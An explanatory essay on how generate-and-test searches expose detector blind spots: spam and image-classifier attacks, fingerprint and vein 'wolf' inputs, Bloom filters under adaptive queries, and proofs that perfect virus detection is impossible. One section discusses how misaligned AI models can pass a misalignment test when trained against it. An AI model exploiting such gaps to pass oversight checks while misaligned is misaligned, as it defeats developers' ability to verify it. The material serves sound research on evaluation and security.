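# Searching for inputs that set off a detector: how generated candidates expose blind spots, and what defends against it

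## What a detector is and what it means to search against it

A detector is a procedure that takes an input and returns either "flagged" or "not flagged". A spam filter does this with emails, a virus scanner with files, and a fingerprint matcher with pairs of prints. Its owner wants it to flag inputs with a particular property, such as emails that are spam or pairs of prints from the same finger. People usually rate a detector by how often it is wrong on inputs from ordinary use.

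That rating is a poor guide to how the detector performs on inputs chosen with it in mind. A searcher, who may be an attacker or the owner checking their own work, can produce many candidates, run each one through the detector and keep those it flags. This may turn up inputs that ordinary use almost never supplies, including some on which the detector is wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists among the early cases of this problem two research groups that showed in 2004 how to fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. By 2013, others had found an effective way to fool neural networks.

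### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors compute a score s(x) for an input x, then flag x if the score is above a threshold t and let it pass otherwise. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from the company's machine learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The score is only the model's output, though it may look like the chance that an email is spam. Whether the email really is spam is a separate fact, and an independent judgment of that fact is called ground truth.

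*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy detector that is easier to reason about than a spam filter. Paul Christiano wrote the post in November 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. In the example, a program reads a string of 10,000 bits as drawing instructions and renders a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Some bits might specify lines of a certain width in certain places, others might specify circles or squares, and others might turn single pixels on or off. Someone then trains a detector to notice a square in roughly the centre of the picture. The detector usually fires because the string specified a square there. If the picture is noisy enough, it may also fire because four separate lines happen to lie where the sides of a square would.

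Christiano was interested in telling these two cases apart by looking at the computation inside the program and the detector, and the post does not call either case a mistake. But if the owner wants to know whether the string called for a central square, the four lucky lines are a false alarm, which is a flagged input that lacks the property. The opposite error is a miss, an input that has the property but is not flagged. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses the textbook names for these errors, false positive and false negative.

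Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the detector runs on 10,000 ordinary pictures, 1,000 of which have a central square. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Squares flagged | Squares not flagged (misses) | Other pictures flagged (false alarms) | Other pictures not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 990 | 10 | 90 | 8,910 |
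| 0.80 | 950 | 50 | 9 | 8,991 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 200 | 1 | 8,999 |

Raising the threshold can only remove pictures from the flagged set, so false alarms fall and misses rise. The natural error rate is the share of inputs the detector gets wrong when they come from ordinary use rather than a search. At a threshold of 0.80 it is 59 in 10,000, or 0.59%. At that threshold, the detector flags 0.1% of the pictures without a square and misses 5% of the pictures with one. The best row of the table depends on how bad each kind of error is for the owner.

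The 0.1% depends on both the detector and the particular stream of pictures it receives. Barreno and colleagues point out that many learning methods assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and that an attacker who controls some of the inputs can easily break this assumption. The strings whose lines happen to frame the centre form a blind spot, a set of inputs on which the detector is reliably wrong. These strings rarely come up in ordinary use, but a searcher can look for them deliberately. Even the strictest threshold in the table leaves one false alarm, which may be all the searcher needs.

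For this reason, people who worry about searchers often ask for the worst-case error rate instead, which is the probability of error on the input the detector is most likely to get wrong. For a detector that always gives the same answer to the same input, this rate is 1 if any input causes an error, however low the natural error rate is.

### Generate, test, select

The search is a loop. A candidate generator proposes an input, and the searcher runs the detector on it and reads the answer, which counts as one query. If the answer is the wanted one, the searcher keeps the candidate. Otherwise, the searcher discards it and the loop starts again. In the simplest version, each candidate is independent of the last, while in adaptive search, earlier answers shape the next candidate. For example, the searcher might slightly move one line in the best picture so far and keep the change only if the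 score goes up. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls this rule hill climbing and describes it as common in this kind of attack.

The plain version of the search, applied to the square detector, tosses a coin 10,000 times, renders the picture, runs the detector, and repeats. It discards most of the pictures. The flagged ones include pictures with a real square and pictures with four lines that happen to set off the detector without forming one, and the detector gives the same answer for both. In a comment under the forum copy of the post, Christiano (2022) writes the simplest form of this situation as a circuit, C(x) := A(x) or B(x). An output of 1 doesn't show which half was responsible.

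The mix of flagged pictures depends on the candidate generator. If coin-tossed strings behaved like the pictures in the table, at a threshold of 0.80 a pile of 959 flagged pictures would contain 950 squares and 9 accidents. If the searcher rewrites the generator so that it never issues the instruction for a square, every flagged picture is a false alarm. If the generator also favours long lines near the centre, the flags should come much more often. The searcher can make these changes without learning how the detector works, just by thinking about what might resemble a square. Real attackers often succeed with similarly crude guesses. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had made those 100 by cropping, masking or blurring images,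 without running an optimiser.

The power of a search depends on the generator, what the searcher can see, and the number of queries. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate which small change to an input will move the score fastest. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the model's architecture but not its parameters.

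A black-box search is much easier when the detector returns a score instead of only yes or no. Suppose three lines are in place and the fourth is a little short. With scores, the searcher sees 0.62, lengthens the line, sees 0.70 and knows to carry on. With yes-or-no answers, both pictures come back "not flagged", so the searcher can't tell that the second is closer. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts powerful score-based attacks at dozens of queries and attacks that see only the final label at thousands. NIST gives a typical figure of under 1,000 queries for recent black-box techniques. These counts are for changing an existing input slightly until a classifier gets it wrong, so they don't show how long a search using random inputs would take, which depends on how rarely such inputs set off the detector by chance.

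More feedback does not always improve a search, at least with existing methods. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, then built a new one for classifiers that return only their few highest scores. The new attack beat all earlier ones in that setting but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use the label alone, so this seems to be a gap in technique and should not reassure an owner who publishes partial scores.

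Some detectors return nothing to outsiders. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) gives the examples of hospitals that watch for unusual access to patient records and companies that scan their networks for malware. An attacker there may have to rely on indirect signs, such as planted malware that stops contacting its operator, and these signs may be slow to appear. The attacker can instead train a substitute detector, search against it, and hope that the real one makes the same errors. Suya and colleagues note that success then depends on how similar the two detectors' decision boundaries are.

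The number of queries also has practical limits. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the price of each query, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. An attacker may instead hold the detector on their own hardware, sealed in an encrypted enclave, where they cannot read its parameters but can query it without anyone keeping count.

### When a flag is an error

At the end of the loop, the searcher has a set of flagged inputs, some of which the detector may have flagged correctly. In the coin-tossing example, the detector had flagged most of the pictures correctly, and someone still had to find the nine it had flagged wrongly. To find such errors, the searcher needs ground truth from a source other than the detector.

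With the square detector, the searcher can easily check whether a flag is correct. The bit string is a list of drawing instructions, so the searcher can decode it and see whether a central square is on the list. Even here, the answer depends on what the owner meant by the property. Flagging four lines that meet at the corners is correct if the owner cares about what is visible in the picture, but a false alarm if the owner cares about whether the list contains a square. The searcher can't count errors until they have settled the definition.

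Research on image classifiers mostly infers the true label of a candidate instead of checking it. The attacks that Suya and colleagues survey start from an image whose label is known, allow only a small change, and assume that the label still holds, so a changed answer from the classifier counts as an error without anyone inspecting the image. This is reasonable while the changes are too small to matter to a person. But it confines the search to inputs close to ones already labelled, and a random bit string isn't close to any. For other inputs, the true label may have to come from manual sorting or from running the input on a test system to see what it does, as Barreno and colleagues say of the labels a learner needs. Both can take far more work than a query.

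Christiano's second example, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, treats the Fermat test as a detector of prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and flags n as prime if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, so there are no misses. Almost all composite numbers fail, and a second try with a different a removes most of the false alarms. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a, so repeating the test doesn't catch them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

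Someone who picks numbers at random and runs the test will almost never find a Carmichael number. Christiano considers a searcher who wants a large number that passes the test and also has some property P, which is rare among primes and common among composites. If, for illustration, one passing number in a million is a Carmichael number, and P holds for half of those but for only one prime in ten million, then Carmichael numbers outnumber primes by five to one among passing numbers with P. The searcher was not looking for errors, but requiring P selects for them, so a test with a natural error rate close to zero is now wrong most of the time.

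Running the Fermat test again doesn't help, because a Carmichael number passes every time. The check has to use a method that doesn't have the same blind spot. For 561, long division by hand is enough. For very large numbers, nobody had a fast test that could tell Carmichael numbers from primes until the 1970s.

### Which error, and who is looking

So far the searcher has mostly wanted false alarms. A searcher who wants misses runs the same loop, but starts with a string that does call for a central square, adds clutter, and stops when the score drops below the threshold. Barreno and colleagues give examples of both motives: a virus author wants the virus to pass as harmless, while an unscrupulous merchant wants a security filter to mistake a rival web store's customers for intruders and block them. Both can work by probing the detector as it stands. The same paper also covers tampering with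 the detector's training data, which is a different kind of attack.

The candidate generator has to meet different requirements in the two searches. The virus author has to hide the property without losing it, since a file that no longer infects anything is useless to them. NIST notes that methods developed on images often produce infeasible examples when applied to network traffic. Someone searching for false alarms needs inputs without the property, which are often easier to generate. If the property is rare and hard to produce by accident, nearly all randomly generated inputs will lack it, so a flag on one of them is almost certainly an error. The merchant has a harder task, because a particular rival's traffic has to set off the filter.

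A detector's owner also has a reason to search. NIST gives testing a system against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and the owner is best placed to run such a test because they have the parameters and can make unlimited queries. The owner also wants more from the search than an attacker, who may need only one picture that wrongly sets off the square detector. Blocking that picture fixes very little if the detector still fires when the same four lines move two pixels to the left.

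## How many random tries it takes to set off a detector

Suppose a searcher does not know where a detector's blind spots are and draws candidates at random until one sets it off. Each candidate has the same probability p of setting off the detector, regardless of earlier results. Each try uses one query and fails with probability 1 − p, which puts the searcher back at the start. The mean number of tries, m, therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, so m = 1/p.

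If each random try independently has a chance p of setting off the detector, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 10,000, the searcher has an even chance of a flag after about 6,900 tries and a 95% chance after about 30,000. The mean number of tries is 10,000, which is higher than 6,900 because a few very long searches raise the average. For any small p, an even chance takes about 0.7/p tries and a 95% chance takes about 3/p, so if flags are ten times rarer, a random search takes ten times as long.

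One in 10,000 is a realistic figure. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face readers. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) says a reader at the top level must wrongly accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers. The share of strangers wrongly accepted is called the false accept rate, or FAR. The same formula also applies when a user enrols several fingers, because a stranger's finger then has several chances to match. With B fingers on file, FIDO calculates the combined rate as 1 − (1 − FAR)^B. A vendor whose rate for one finger is 1 in 50,000 can let users enrol five and stay within the limit, while a vendor at exactly 1 in 10,000 can allow only one.

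Someone standing at a reader will rarely get thousands of tries. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cap consecutive failures at 50, or at 100 if the system also checks for fakes. If each random try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 tries give about a 1% chance.

The formula can also overestimate the searcher's chance of success, because it assumes p is the same on every try. Suppose half the readers in a building accept 2 in 10,000 strangers and the other half never accept any. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but a searcher who picks one reader at random and stays with it can't get above a 50% chance, no matter how many tries they make. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar gap for a language model given ten attempts at each maths problem. The model's average solve rate was 27% per attempt, from which the formula predicts a 96% chance of solving a problem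 at least once. Using each problem's own solve rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### What a run without flags proves

An owner can use the same arithmetic to estimate how large p could still be after n random tries without a flag. The chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If p were larger than this, the tries would have had a better than 95% chance of producing a flag. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and describe it as very accurate for large n.

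The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out a 3% risk of cutting one.

If a detector raises no flag in 10,000 tries, p could still be 3 in 10,000, and a searcher would then need only about 3,300 tries on average. Lowering that upper bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tries without a flag. A searcher would need about the same number for a 95% chance of setting off the detector at that rate, so the owner has to do about as much work as the searcher they hope to rule out. Ruling out much smaller rates requires methods other than counting tries.

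The tries also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with people. FIDO's laboratories test the 1-in-10,000 requirement on 245 subjects, who form 29,890 pairs, close to the 30,000 given by the rule, although FIDO requires only 80% confidence. But each subject appears in 244 of the pairs, so one unusual finger can affect many of them.

The results of even a perfectly independent test apply only to the generator that produced the candidates. If 30,000 coin-tossed pictures fail to set off the square detector, its owner has learned little about pictures with long lines near the centre.

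### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are correct follows from three numbers. Let b be the base rate, the share of candidates that have the property. Let d be the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of the other candidates that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged candidates that really have the property is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

At a threshold of 0.80, the square detector had d = 95% and f = 0.1%. With those rates fixed, the number of random tries needed to set it off depends heavily on how often the generator draws a square.

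| Share of candidates with a square | Share of flagged candidates with a square |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for software that checks a language model's solutions to maths problems. If the checker passes every correct solution and a fixed share of wrong ones, the proportion of passed solutions that are wrong always rises as the model gets worse at maths. A searcher therefore has to stay near the top of the table to find correct solutions, or real squares, and near the bottom to find false alarms.

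Both d and f depend on the generator as well as the detector. Iyengar measured f for a fixed set of programming tests, using programs written by 17 language models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o's mistakes were subtler. An owner who measures f on one source of candidates can't assume it will hold for another.

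More tries do not improve the share in the table. If s is the chance that a random candidate sets off the detector, and the searcher picks at random among the flagged candidates, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a real hit after N tries is

(share of flagged candidates that are real) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the blind-search formula, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor does not contain N, so with enough tries a searcher is almost sure to get a flag, but the chance that the flagged input is a real square stays at 8.7%.

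### Resampling and optimising

Matt MacDermott works through a case like this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post. The candidates are AI models, and the property is being aligned, which roughly means having the goals the developers intended. In his example, only 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model. 90% of aligned models pass the developers' test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes is as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

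MacDermott compares two ways to get a model that passes. Developers can save the test for the end, throw away any model that fails, and train another with a new idea from the list. They are then drawing at random from the models that pass, so half the time they end up with an aligned one. Or they can build the test into training, which pushes each model towards passing. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that passes, so a small push can make it pass while still misaligned. In the extreme case, all 1,000 models pass but only 100 are aligned, so the chance of getting an aligned one falls back to 10%.

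The 50% follows from the numbers in the example, but the 10% depends on the path that training takes, so MacDermott offers it only as the probable result.

The post also gives a less technical example, in which Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. They test whether someone can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street until one of them can do it, and that person very likely speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the test, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. Alice's candidates had no chance to adapt to the test, but Bob's poster gave people that chance, which raised f in Bayes' rule from almost nothing to almost 1.

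A searcher who draws pictures by tossing coins is in Alice's position. However many pictures they try, about 9 in every 959 flagged ones will be accidents, as long as the base rate stays at 1 in 10. A searcher who starts with pictures that contain no square and adjusts the lines to raise the score is in Bob's position, and most of the flagged pictures they find will be accidents.

Many real procedures fall between these two. MacDermott concedes that developers who select models by a test score usually let earlier scores guide what they try next, and want the highest possible score, not just a pass. Iyengar analysed one intermediate procedure, in which the searcher draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the chance that this candidate is a real hit approaches the share of real hits among candidates at the very top of the score range. That share can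 be higher or lower than the share among all flagged candidates. With a score that combined several automated judges, the highest-scoring answers to a set of maths problems were right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by the judges' yes-or-no verdicts. On a set of hard science questions, the highest-scoring answers were right only about 43% of the time, worse than with a single yes-or-no verdict.

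MacDermott answers one objection to the argument, which is that the real numbers may be much worse than those in the example. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. MacDermott accepts this and claims only that resampling keeps whatever information the test provides, which is little when the test is poor.

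A commenter objected that the ideas may succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do. The reply was that testing still helps when some ideas work and others don't. That seems right, but the 50% no longer holds. Suppose the easy and hard cases are equally likely, with 20% of ideas working in the easy case and none in the hard one, so the average is still 10%. In the easy case, 69% of the models that pass are aligned. In the hard case, the developers keep going until a misaligned model passes by luck. Overall, the chance of getting an aligned model falls to about 35%. It is lower still after a long run of failures. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance that it is aligned is only about 21%.

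Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a short set of tests, then used a much more thorough set to judge whether that program was correct. Later passes were more likely to be false, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and false passes were more common on the hard tasks that remained. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing.

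*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a full-length reply to MacDermott, disputes the other half of the argument, that training on the test is always worse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by d/f. Training on the test may push d/f down towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, resampling turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test would beat that if it made more than half of all models aligned, even if every model then passed and the test became useless. The reply suggests that this could happen if training begins while a model is too weak to fake a pass and the values it learns at that stage persist.

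So MacDermott's conclusion does not hold for all training. It is better supported for a searcher who wants false alarms, because that searcher is trying to pass the test without acquiring the property and has no reason to raise the base rate.

### The average input and the worst one

A random search can only be as good as its generator, and p is an average over whatever the generator produces. A searcher who knows how the detector works may be able to skip the average and go straight to a much better input. Biometrics researchers have a measure for this. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, use the word "wolf" for an input that falsely matches the stored records, or templates, of several people. Let H be the set of inputs taken from real people, A the set of all possible inputs, including those from artificial objects, and T the set of templates. The false accept rate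 and the wolf attack probability, or WAP, are then

FAR = average over s in H of (average over t in T of Pr[match(s, t) = accept])

WAP = maximum over s in A of (average over t in T of Pr[match(s, t) = accept]).

Both formulas assume the attacker knows nothing about the victim's finger, so they average over templates. FAR is the success rate of an impostor who presents their own finger, and FIDO warns that it gives no information about a dedicated attack. WAP is the success rate of an impostor who presents the best possible fake, so it can't be lower than FAR but can be much higher. If one input in 10,000 matches everybody and the rest match nobody, FAR is 1 in 10,000 and WAP is 1.

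Une and colleagues first applied the measure to a method of matching fingerprints by minutiae, small features of the ridges. In their calculation, a minutia can occupy any of 400 positions and point in any of four directions. A template has 40 minutiae, and the method accepts a print if at least 25 agree in both position and direction. For a random print that also has 40 minutiae, the chance of acceptance is about 2⁻¹¹¹. But a print with a minutia in every position matches all 40 of the template's positions, so only the directions are left to chance. Its chance of acceptance is about 2⁻²¹, so the mean number of tries, 1/p, falls from about 2¹¹¹ to about 2 million.

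Earlier researchers had pointed out that a system could easily spot and reject a print with so many minutiae. Une and colleagues did not dispute this but argued that the matching method should first be judged without such extra checks.

Their second example was more extreme. A published method of recognising people by their finger veins shrinks the image to 80 by 60 pixels and labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous. It then counts the pixels that are vein in one image and background in the other, and divides by the total number of vein pixels in the two images. The images match if this ratio is no higher than the threshold. Ambiguous pixels never count as mismatches, so an image made entirely of them has a ratio of zero against every template and matches everyone, however strict the threshold. Une and colleagues found this input by reading the algorithm, without making any queries.

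That result covered only the matching step. To fool a real reader, an attacker needs an object that the camera and image processing turn into ambiguous pixels. Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues tried to make one in *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*. They stacked orange rubber plates until the stack let through about as much infrared light as a finger, then added a white plastic plate and a transparent sheet with a printed pattern. Noise and uneven light made some pixels register as vein or background instead of ambiguous. The fake still matched 51.6% of 280 images of 70 human fingers, at a threshold where the false accept and false rejection rates were both 1.6%.

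At that threshold, an impostor using their own finger would need to try about 60 victims on average to get one match, while two would usually be enough with the fake. The researchers built the system themselves from the published method, so the experiment does not give a match rate for any commercial reader.

These figures count different victims, not repeated attempts on one. A fake that fails against a particular template will mostly fail again, so the attacker needs a different one. Une and colleagues proved that matching every template takes at least 1/WAP fakes, because no single fake can match more than a share WAP of the templates. If WAP is 1 in 1,000, the attacker needs at least 1,000 fakes, and probably more, because some will match the same people.

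Kojima, Shigetomi and colleagues (2008) report a smaller gap for iris recognition in *A Theoretical Study on Wolf Attack Probability in Iris-pattern Recognition Systems*. The standard method converts an iris into a string of bits and ignores any bits hidden by eyelids or lashes. When fewer bits remain, it applies a stricter threshold to keep FAR at 1 in a million. This correction depends on how many bits are hidden but not on which ones. Bits along the same radius of the iris carry overlapping information, so an input that leaves mostly such bits visible is easier to match by chance than the correction allows for. Using images from 60 people, the researchers calculated that carefully choosing which bits to hide would raise the false match rate to about 1 in 1,000. They did not build an artificial eye to test this.

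*A Theoretical Framework for Constructing Matching Algorithms Secure against Wolf Attack* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2013) describes a better correction, which sets a separate threshold for each input based on how that input scores against the population. An input that resembles everyone then has to meet a much stricter threshold than an ordinary finger, and one made entirely of ambiguous pixels would have to be refused. The paper shows that this can bring WAP down almost to FAR if the owner has a perfect estimate of every input's score distribution. An owner can estimate those distributions for ordinary fingers by collecting samples, but an attacker can present something unlike any of those samples.

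## Why any detector over inputs that can be listed is open to search

Une and colleagues found the input that fools a finger-vein matcher by reading the matcher's algorithm. A searcher who can't read the algorithm and doesn't know where the blind spots are can still try every possible input. This is rarely practical, but working out when it would succeed helps distinguish detectors that have no errors from detectors whose errors are only hard to find.

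Most detectors take strings of bits, which a searcher can list in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every finite string has a place on this list. The searcher runs the detector on each string in order. If the detector flags any string, the first one it flags has some position k, and the searcher reaches it on query k. A searcher who also knows the correct answer for every string can compare it with the detector's answer, and will reach the first false alarm or miss in the same way, if there is one.

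The argument applies only to inputs that someone can list. Nobody can list every possible finger, but a fingerprint reader records each finger as a digital image of fixed size, and there are finitely many such images.

Testing the strings one at a time also requires the detector to answer on every string. If it runs forever on the third, a searcher who waits for it never gets to the fourth. A searcher with their own copy of the detector can avoid this by running it on the first string for one step, then on the first two strings for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. This eventually finds every input the detector would flag. If the detector draws fresh random numbers for each query, it may flag an input on some runs and not on others, so one pass through the list may miss it.

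None of this shows that there are errors to find. Suppose a company stores its million customers' email addresses in full in a table, and its detector flags exactly the addresses in that table. A searcher could try addresses forever without finding an error, and would never learn that there are none, because there are always more addresses to try.

The argument also does not show that the search ends in a reasonable time. At a billion queries a second, trying every 32-bit string takes about four seconds, and trying every 64-bit string takes about 585 years. The square detector reads 10,000-bit strings, and the number of possible strings of that length has more than 3,000 digits. For inputs of this size, the order of the list matters more than its completeness. If a list of finger-vein images starts with the image in which every pixel is marked ambiguous, the searcher finds a universal match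 on the first query, but if the list is reversed, that image comes last. The candidate generators in the previous sections in effect move promising inputs to the front of the list.

### Errors that no detector can avoid

The customer table makes no errors because it stores every address in full. With less memory, errors become unavoidable. A detector with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If there are more possible customer lists than states, two different lists must produce the same state, and the detector then gives the same answers for both. Some address is on one list but not the other, so the detector's answer for that address is wrong for one of the lists.

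Errors are also unavoidable if the detector's input omits information that the property depends on. The square detector receives only the picture, so it can't distinguish strings that call for a square from strings that produce the same picture with four lines. Suppose the owner wants to detect strings that call for a square, and 90 of every 100 strings that produce this picture do. The best policy is to flag the picture every time and be wrong 10% of the time, and more memory or computing power would not reduce that error.

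For some properties, no detector is always right, even one with unlimited memory and a complete view of its input. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, meaning programs that infect other programs. Suppose a detector D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on the program's own code, infects other files if D returns "not a virus", and leaves them alone if D returns "virus". D would be wrong about this program in either case.

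Anyone with a copy of D can use Cohen's argument to write a specific program that D misclassifies, without querying D. The owner might add that program to a list of exceptions, but the detector with the exception is a new program, and the same method produces a program that the new detector gets wrong.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, proves the same result using the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. His proof, much like Cohen's, uses a program that checks whether it will finish and then does the opposite. Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. He takes any program P and redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the file system, so that P itself can't infect anything. He then adds an instruction to infect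 a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus exactly when P finishes, so detecting viruses perfectly would mean deciding whether any program finishes. Since no program can do that, any virus detector must give a wrong answer, or no answer, on some input.

The same is true of almost any question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem (1951), no program can decide in every case whether other programs' behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, which are easy to check. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for malware, including for detecting programs that misbehave only when triggered.

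These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. Evans points out that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so simulating a program for that many steps would show whether it finishes. If it is still running by then, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. But one kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2,400 possible states, so this method is impractical for a virus scanner.

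The proofs also allow for many useful detectors. Cohen notes that any particular virus can be detected, for example by its first line, although its author can then change that line. A detector that flags every program containing an instruction to write to a file will never miss a virus of this kind, but it will raise an enormous number of false alarms. Cohen accepts that a practical detector would both miss some viruses and raise some false alarms.

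If no program can decide a property, the searcher has no program that can check every verdict the detector gives. The searcher can still prove a miss by running an unflagged program on an isolated machine and seeing it infect a file. By running many programs a few steps at a time, as above, the searcher would eventually find every miss. A false alarm is harder to prove, because a flagged program that has done nothing for a year might still infect something later.

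### Why a Bloom filter makes mistakes

A Bloom filter saves memory by allowing some errors, and their rate can be calculated. The filter checks whether an input belongs to a stored set, such as a list of email addresses. It consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, each of which maps an address to a position in the row. To store an address, the owner computes its positions and sets those bits to 1. The filter flags an address if all the bits at its positions are 1.

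Suppose the row has 12 bits and there are two hash functions. Storing Ann's address sets bits 3 and 8 to 1, and storing Bob's sets bits 5 and 11. If Eve's address happens to hash to positions 3 and 11, the filter flags it even though nobody stored it, because Ann's address set one of those bits and Bob's set the other. The filter never misses a stored address, because its bits never go back to 0.

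Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, start from a bound that Carter and others proved in 1978. Let n be the number of stored inputs and ε the highest acceptable chance of flagging an input outside the set. Any filter that has no misses then needs roughly

n log(1/ε) bits,

with the logarithm in base 2, as long as the number of possible inputs, u, is greater than n²/ε.

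The bound follows from a rough count. There are about uⁿ/n! sets of n inputs that can be drawn from u possible inputs. A filter in a given state flags about εu inputs. Since it must flag everything in the stored set, that state can represent only the roughly (εu)ⁿ/n! sets drawn from those εu inputs. Dividing the first count by the second shows that the filter needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ states, which takes n log(1/ε) bits.

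For a million addresses and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the minimum is about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Bloom's original design needs about 14.4 million bits. Storing the addresses in full at 20 characters each would take 160 million bits but avoid errors.

A searcher who tries random addresses on a filter with this error rate will find a false alarm about once in every 1,000 tries, and no design can prevent that without using more memory. But a good design might prevent the searcher from using earlier answers to find false alarms more often.

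### A searcher who learns from the answers

The usual analysis of a Bloom filter assumes that the inputs have nothing to do with the filter's random choices, such as its hash functions. Naor and Yogev drop this assumption and define a game:

1. The searcher chooses the set of n inputs, and the owner builds a filter for it.
2. The searcher makes up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. They can't look inside the filter.
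3. The searcher names a new input that is neither in the set nor among the queries, and wins if the filter flags it.

A filter is resilient to t queries if no efficient searcher can win with probability above ε. A searcher is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The rule that the input must be new reflects how people use these filters. In one of Naor and Yogev's examples, a filter stores trusted senders' addresses and lets their emails through. A spammer can send test messages to their own account to see which addresses the filter accepts. An abused address is easy to block, so the spammer wants many new ones from few tests. In another, a web cache uses a filter to check whether it holds a page before looking on a slow disk. An attacker can tell from the response time whether the filter raised a false alarm, and can then overload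 the disk by requesting many pages that cause one. Each page works only once, because the cache stores it afterwards.

A searcher can immediately win this game against an ordinary Bloom filter with public hash functions. They know the set, so they can build an identical filter on their own computer and look for false alarms there without querying the original.

Hiding the hash functions makes the search harder, but whether any compact filter can resist every efficient searcher depends on an open question in cryptography. Naor and Yogev proved that such filters exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography relies on them. The theorem excludes trivial cases, such as a filter with enough memory to store the whole set or one with so few false alarms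 that nobody could find any.

One-way functions are necessary because without them a searcher could copy the filter from its answers to random inputs. The searcher records the answers and looks for a setting of the filter's m bits of memory that would have produced all of them. A setting that disagrees with the real filter on a share γ of inputs matches all the answers to t random queries with probability (1 − γ)^t. There are at most 2^m settings, so after about m/γ queries, it is very likely that no setting with that much error still fits. Any setting that does fit is then a good copy of the filter, and the searcher can use it to find new false alarms in private. The copy has to be very accurate because false alarms are only a small share of inputs.

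The difficult part is finding a setting of the memory that fits the answers. A searcher with unlimited computing power can try all 2^m settings. An efficient searcher can't, but if one-way functions did not exist, it could easily work back from the answers to a setting that fits, because the answers are easy to compute from the memory.

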